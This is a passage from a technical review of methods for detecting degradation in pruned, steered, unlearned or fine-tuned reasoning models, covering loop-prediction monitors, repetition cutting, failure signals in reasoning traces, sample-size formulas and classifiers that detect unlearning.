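While a model is writing, software could use failure signatures to stop a response that is going wrong, as Jha did when rerunning responses that had looped. An evaluator could also use them to judge whether a modification to the model went too far. One looping response is weak evidence of damage because unmodified models loop too, so the evaluator needs failure rates over many responses.

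### Predicting a loop before the text repeats

The monitor in *Circular Reasoning* looks for signs of a coming statement loop in the model's hidden states. For each sentence i, it averages the last layer's hidden states to get a vector hᵢ and computes a score:

xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

The researchers got w and b by training a linear classifier to tell sentences in loops from sentences in normal reasoning. A score above zero means that the sentence resembles one from a loop. Normal traces contain a few such sentences as well, so the monitor adds up the evidence with CUSUM:

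Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in responses that don't loop. S stays near zero while the scores vary around r, and climbs when they stay above it. The monitor raises an alarm once S has been above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

For example, if r is −3, six sentences with scores of −4, −2, −3.5, 0, 1 and 2 give S values of 0, 1, 0.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 12.5. With a threshold of 10, the sixth sentence is the first to count toward an alarm.

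The researchers tested the monitor on eight unmodified models with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal LoopBench responses per model. It caught 64–76% of the loops before the text began to repeat, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead, and raised false alarms on 24–34% of the normal responses. When one sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger an alarm, the monitor caught 72–86% of the loops, but false alarms rose to 40–62%.

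These false-alarm rates are surprisingly high given how the researchers set the threshold. For each model, they multiplied the highest value of S among 50 normal calibration responses by 1.2 to 1.5. A new response of the same kind should exceed the highest of 50 earlier ones only about 2% of the time (1/51). The paper doesn't explain why the rates are higher, so anyone using the monitor should remeasure its false-alarm rate.

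The same researchers also report classifiers that distinguish looping hidden states from normal ones with over 99% accuracy in two models. That task is much easier because the loops had already started, and a simple check of the text could have found them too.

### How many alarms are right

Whether an alarm is likely to be right depends on how common loops are. If a share π of responses loop, and the monitor catches a share s of the loops and raises false alarms on a share f of the other responses, then the share of alarms that are right is:

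sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, s is 0.74 and f is 0.24. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 responses at each of the two loop rates the researchers measured for this model.

| Questions | Responses that loop | Loops caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (6.7% loop) | 67 | 49 | 224 | 18% |
| LoopBench (45% loop) | 449 | 332 | 132 | 72% |

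On competition problems, more than four in five alarms would interrupt a response that wasn't going to loop. These figures are approximate, because the loop rates come from sampling at temperature 0.6 and the AIME rate is based on only 2 looping responses out of 30. If a badly damaged model looped in 80% of its responses, and s and f stayed the same, over 90% of the alarms would be correct.

Early warning is worthwhile only if it saves more tokens than its false alarms waste. For this model, an early alarm comes about 1,660 tokens before the repetition. On AIME, the 49 correct alarms would therefore save about 82,000 tokens compared with stopping each loop when its text starts to repeat. There are also 224 false alarms, so the saving is about 370 tokens per false alarm. If interrupting a good response wastes more than this on average, for example because the model has to start again, waiting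 for the repetition uses fewer tokens. On LoopBench, the break-even point is about 4,200 tokens per false alarm.

A loop may also be easier to break when it is caught early. When the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude after an early alarm, the 7B model closed its trace within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they inserted it after three repetitions. For the distilled Llama model, the rates were 74% and 70%. With 50 loops per model, these differences amount to four responses for the 7B model and two for the Llama model.

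The monitor may need new settings for every modified copy of a model. If an intervention raises every sentence's score by a constant c, S gains an extra c per sentence, so a long enough trace will set off the alarm even if its reasoning is normal. If the intervention lowers every score, the alarm may never go off. Resetting r requires responses that don't loop, and a badly damaged model may produce few of them. Nobody has tested the monitor on modified models, and it doesn't cover number loops.

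### Cutting a response after it starts to loop

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cuts off a loop after it has started. It divides a trace into chunks at blank lines, uses a small language model to turn each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning, and counts the chunk as repetitive if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99. Comparing each new chunk with all earlier ones takes too long during generation, so the method uses a linear classifier trained to make the same judgment from the hidden state at the blank line after the chunk.

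The training data came from 1,000 traces per model. Once a trace had several repetitive chunks in a row, the researchers labeled everything from that point on as repetitive. In use, the software cuts the trace when the classifier flags two chunks in a row, then adds a prompt to finish the answer within a fixed number of tokens.

In the 7B Qwen model, the classifier labeled 88–94% of chunks correctly in seven of eight tests, with a ROC AUC of at least 0.95. The exception was AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, where accuracy fell to 78% and the AUC to 0.80. That test is also the closest to the conditions in which Nguyen and colleagues studied pruned models.

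The training labels may explain the weak result. By the similarity test, 82% of the AIME chunks after the cutting point were repetitive with greedy decoding, but only 14% were at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, the model had usually moved on to new text, which the labels still counted as part of a loop.

The table shows how the complete method affected the 7B model.

| Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
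|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, greedy | 4,925 → 3,399 | 87.6% → 86.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, greedy | 12,974 → 6,027 | 44.9% → 42.4% |
| MATH-500, temperature 0.6 | 3,597 → 3,215 | 90.8% → 90.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, temperature 0.6 | 6,201 → 5,345 | 43.4% → 43.4% |
| AIME 2025, temperature 0.6 | 15,305 → 12,239 | 37.9% → 36.3% |

Across three distilled models, the method saved 25–57% of tokens with greedy decoding but only 1–27% at a temperature of 0.6, so most of what it removes is repetition that sampling already reduces.

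In another of the researchers' experiments, on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.6, cutting the traces without asking for an answer lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%. At least 11.5% of the responses must therefore have been heading for a correct answer when the software cut them. Asking for an answer after the cut brought accuracy back to 89.7%, so a detector with many false alarms can still be useful if the action it triggers does little harm.

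Xie and colleagues trained one classifier per model and tested only unmodified models. A classifier trained on the original model might still work on pruned copies, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the direction separating finishing from looping was similar across sparsities. It is less likely to work after R²MU, which moves some activations toward a random vector.

### Signs of a wrong answer

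Other text tests look for unproductive reasoning, whether or not it repeats. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, use six measures that need only word patterns and counts:

- repeated n-grams
- expressions of doubt, such as "let me reconsider"
- announcements that the model is giving up an approach
- statements that a result is impossible
- numbers that the model works out three or more times
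- responses much longer than others to the same question

Giving up an approach was the best predictor of failure and was 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones. In 960 AIME traces from a 4-billion-parameter model, the wrong traces had more recalculated numbers and more contradictions than the correct ones, even among traces of similar length.

This doesn't show that the behaviors cause errors, because hard problems lead to both false starts and wrong answers. More importantly, these traces came from an undamaged model. A count of abandoned approaches can help decide which responses to distrust, but it is evidence of damage only if it is higher than the original model's count on the same questions.

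### Comparing a modified model with the original

To judge a modified model, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose prompts from hard reasoning problems, from the subject that the intervention targets, from closely related subjects and from unrelated ones.
2. Run the unmodified model and several doses of the intervention on the same prompts, with the same temperature, sampling cutoff and token budget.
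3. For every response, record why generation stopped, whether the trace is valid, how long it is and how much of it is repeated.
4. Compare each dose with the unmodified model, then confirm the chosen dose on new prompts.

The mix of prompts matters because quantization did the most damage on hard problems, R²MU on the material it targeted, and fine-tuning on subjects close to its training examples.

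Testing several intervention strengths shows where the damage starts and makes chance results easier to recognize, but the failure rate may not keep rising with strength. When Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength, the response to one request went from repeated tags to almost nothing, which a loop test would count as an improvement.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used a rule of this kind to decide how long to train during unlearning. Kaleem tested each model every 20 or 40 steps and kept the first version that met three conditions:

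- It answered at most 15% of the questions about forgotten people correctly.
- Its accuracy on retained people was at least 80% of the original model's.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the original model's.

Gradient difference never met all three criteria. By the time Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the people it was trained to forget had fallen to 8%, its perplexity had reached 1.40 times the original. The rule rejected a method that would have looked successful if Kaleem had measured only forgetting. For a reasoning model, a similar rule could also limit the shares of unfinished and missing reasoning traces.

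### How many prompts the comparison needs

The number of prompts depends on how large a change the evaluator wants to detect. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, each model needs about this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the 14B Qwen model left 2.4% of MATH-500 problems unfinished at 50% sparsity and 16.4% at 60%. To tell these rates apart, the calculation is:

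n = 7.85 × (0.0234 + 0.1371) / 0.14² ≈ 65

Both figures come from pruned models, on problems that the unmodified model had solved. The table gives the result for other changes of interest.

| Change | Rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B Qwen, unfinished on MATH-500, 50% and 60% sparsity | 2.4% → 16.4% | 65 |
| The same responses, share correct | 89.2% → 74.3% | 102 |
| 7B Qwen, unfinished on AIME, unmodified and 50% sparsity | 20.0% → 42.5% | 63 |
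| Qwen3-8B, valid traces on GSM8K, before and after fine-tuning | 98.4% → 60.2% | 14 |
| A small rise in unfinished traces | 2.4% → 5.0% | 824 |

Counting unfinished traces takes about a third fewer prompts than measuring accuracy on the same problems. It also doesn't require an answer key, so the evaluator can use real questions from users. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, 65 responses take up to 1.1 million tokens per model.

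The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed when failures are rare. At a rate of 2.4%, 65 responses would contain only one or two failures on average, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, would need closer to 80 prompts. Comparing five doses with the original also gives up to a 25% chance of at least one false positive. Lowering the significance level for each comparison from 5% to 1% limits that chance to 5%, but raises the number of prompts from 65 to 96.

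Several responses to the same question give less information than the same number of responses to different questions. If an evaluator samples m responses per question and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of responses is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, four responses to each of 30 AIME problems are equivalent to about 48 independent responses, not 120. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because comparing them question by question removes much of the variation in difficulty.

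Even if none of 65 responses fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5% (at 95% confidence). A developer who expects a million users may care about much lower rates.

### What repetition and truncation rates can hide

An evaluator who measures repetition only in finished responses may exclude the worst failures. Suppose the original model finishes 95 of 100 responses, 5 of them repetitive, and the modified model finishes 40 of 100, 2 of them repetitive. The repetition rate among finished responses is about 5% for both models. But if the modified model's 60 unfinished responses are all loops, 62 of its 100 responses are repetitive.

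In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed whole parts of models, such as layers or experts, and counted a finished response as repetitive if some 8-gram occurred in it at least three times. They warn that this measure describes the output poorly when many responses hit the token limit. After they removed half the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash, the share of repetitive responses fell from 30.2% to 16.9%, averaged over four benchmarks. By this measure alone, the pruned model would have looked healthier than the original, but it kept only 75.8% of its original accuracy.

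A fall in the number of unfinished responses can also mislead an evaluator into thinking a model has recovered, because a severely damaged model may finish quickly with a wrong answer. Song and Zheng removed layers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and limited its responses to 8,192 tokens. With 30% of the layers gone, its AIME responses averaged 7,806 tokens, and it solved 5.6% of the problems at least once in 512 attempts. With 60% gone, its responses averaged 1,564 tokens and it solved none.

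Comparing response lengths with the original model's would have revealed the problem, since its AIME responses averaged 4,924 tokens. Responses that are much too short are as suspicious as ones that are much too long.

Length and truncation don't always reveal the damage. Song and Zheng took coding problems that the same Qwen model had solved in every attempt and looked at the half with the longer responses (14 problems). They then narrowed the feed-forward network in each layer by 30%. The model now solved these problems in only 29.9% of attempts, but just 2.1% of its responses hit the length limit. At least 68% finished with a wrong answer, which only a test with known answers would detect.

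### Damage that leaves the text readable

Repetition tests can't detect invented facts or missing traces, so the evaluator also needs a judge model for the first and a program that checks the thinking tags for the second. The program takes little enough compute to run throughout training. Twist and colleagues ran theirs every 100 steps, often enough to show that most of Qwen3-8B's loss of chemistry traces happened during the first pass over the data.

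Steering can cause the opposite problem, in which the text falls apart but standard scores hold up. Izawa and colleagues measured three common scores alongside coherence as they increased the steering strength:

- Accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except "hallucination", even at strengths that had already ruined the text.
- Perplexity showed no clear relation to coherence in the Qwen model.
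- Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker steering.

The much larger MMLU losses in *Mind the Performance Gap* came from models that reasoned step by step before they answered. Steering may have little opportunity to disrupt a short answer, but its errors may accumulate over a longer text. MMLU scores also barely reflected the damage that R²MU caused when used without its mathematics term. Evaluations of reasoning models should therefore include questions that need a long response.

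A coherence test can also raise false alarms, because some undamaged reasoning models write traces that are hard to follow.

### Recognizing an unlearned model from its output

A classifier can often detect unlearning from a model's output, even when its answers look normal. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on output from original models and from copies unlearned with RMU or NPO. The classifiers identified the unlearned models with over 90% accuracy, even from responses to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

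The result depends on the unlearning method and on whether the classifier reads the model's answers or its activations. According to the website Paper Notes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a classifier reading answers to MMLU questions recognized RMU with 96% accuracy in the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B, but with only 54% in Zephyr-7B, where guessing would get 50%. It recognized NPO in Zephyr-7B with 99–100% accuracy. When the classifier could read the activations just before the logits, its accuracy for RMU was generally above 90% in all four models tested.

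The classifiers' accuracy also depended on their training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained only on questions about the forgotten subject recognized RMU from MMLU answers with 52% accuracy, while one trained on an equal mix of forgotten and unrelated questions reached 79%.

The classifiers in this work detect that a model has changed, but not whether it was damaged. After RMU, Yi-34B could answer an MMLU question correctly and fluently, and the classifier could still recognize it as unlearned. A developer who rejected every model the classifier recognized would therefore also reject successful unlearning. The classifiers also need examples from models already known to be unlearned, and the four models in the study were ordinary chat models, not reasoning models.

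*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may still be able to work out that a particular fact was a target of unlearning, even if nobody can retrieve the fact itself.

Kaleem found a simpler sign of unlearning: the forgotten answer becomes too improbable. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, made them forget some of these facts, and compared them with models trained from the start without those facts. In some copies, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts remained encoded there. From their answers alone, these copies were almost indistinguishable from models that had never learned the facts (ROC AUC 0.51–0.58).

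The probability of the correct city was much more informative. In GPT-2 Small, its average log-probability was −9 in the model never trained on the facts and between −28 and −46 in the unlearned models. Lack of training on a person would not explain such a low probability for the true city. In both GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, every unlearned model assigned the correct city a lower probability than the corresponding model never trained on the facts in 83–90% of comparisons.

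A developer rarely has a never-taught model, because unlearning is meant to avoid training one. Part of Kaleem's result suggests a check that doesn't need one. The data also included people whom no version of the model had learned about, and NPO lowered the log-probability of their listed cities by 10 to 17. A drop of 10 makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely. The model had no fact to forget about these people, so the change was a side effect. An evaluator could look for it by comparing the unlearned model with the original on invented people, which takes one short pass through each model and no long responses.

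Nobody has tested this on reasoning models or shown how large a drop indicates real harm. It also would not measure whether the model can still write and finish a trace.

### Testing one detector on every kind of intervention

No published study appears to have tested the same detector on all four of unlearning, steering, pruning and fine-tuning. Researchers developed most of the tests for a single kind of intervention and tried the loop monitors only on unmodified models. It is therefore unknown whether a threshold chosen for one intervention would work for another.

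Such a study would need a manageable amount of compute. Four interventions at five doses each, plus the original, make 21 versions of a model. With 96 prompts per version and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, they would generate at most about 33 million tokens. The researchers would also need to measure each version's accuracy to find out whether the failure signatures appear before, with or after the loss of ability.

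Until then, an evaluator has to combine several tests. The table lists what each test is likely to detect and where it can fail.

| Signature | Test | Likely causes | False alarms | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Repeated n-grams or paragraphs, in all responses | Heavy pruning or quantization; strong steering | Tables, code and long decimals; greedy decoding of unmodified models | Reworded loops; very long loops |
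| Trace that never finishes | Reason generation stopped | Heavy pruning or quantization; R²MU | Hard problems; small token budgets | Severe damage that leads to short, wrong answers |
| Trace that ends early | End-of-sequence token before the closing tag | Fine-tuning without traces; very strong steering | A parser that doesn't fit the model's format | Poor traces that close normally |
| Empty or missing trace | Program that reads the thinking tags | Fine-tuning on examples without reasoning | Models that often skipped the trace before | Traces that are valid but very short; subjects not tested |
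| Incoherent tokens | Runs of one token; low probability under the original model | R²MU; very strong steering; some edits of single facts | Mixed languages; unusual but correct traces | Repetition of readable phrases |
| Invented content | Judge model with correct answers | Gradient-based unlearning | Facts that the original model also invents | Inventions in the trace, if the judge reads only the answer |
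| Correct answer abandoned | Search of the trace for the correct answer | Heavy pruning; 3-bit AWQ quantization | A correct value among several guesses | Answers in wording that the search doesn't cover |
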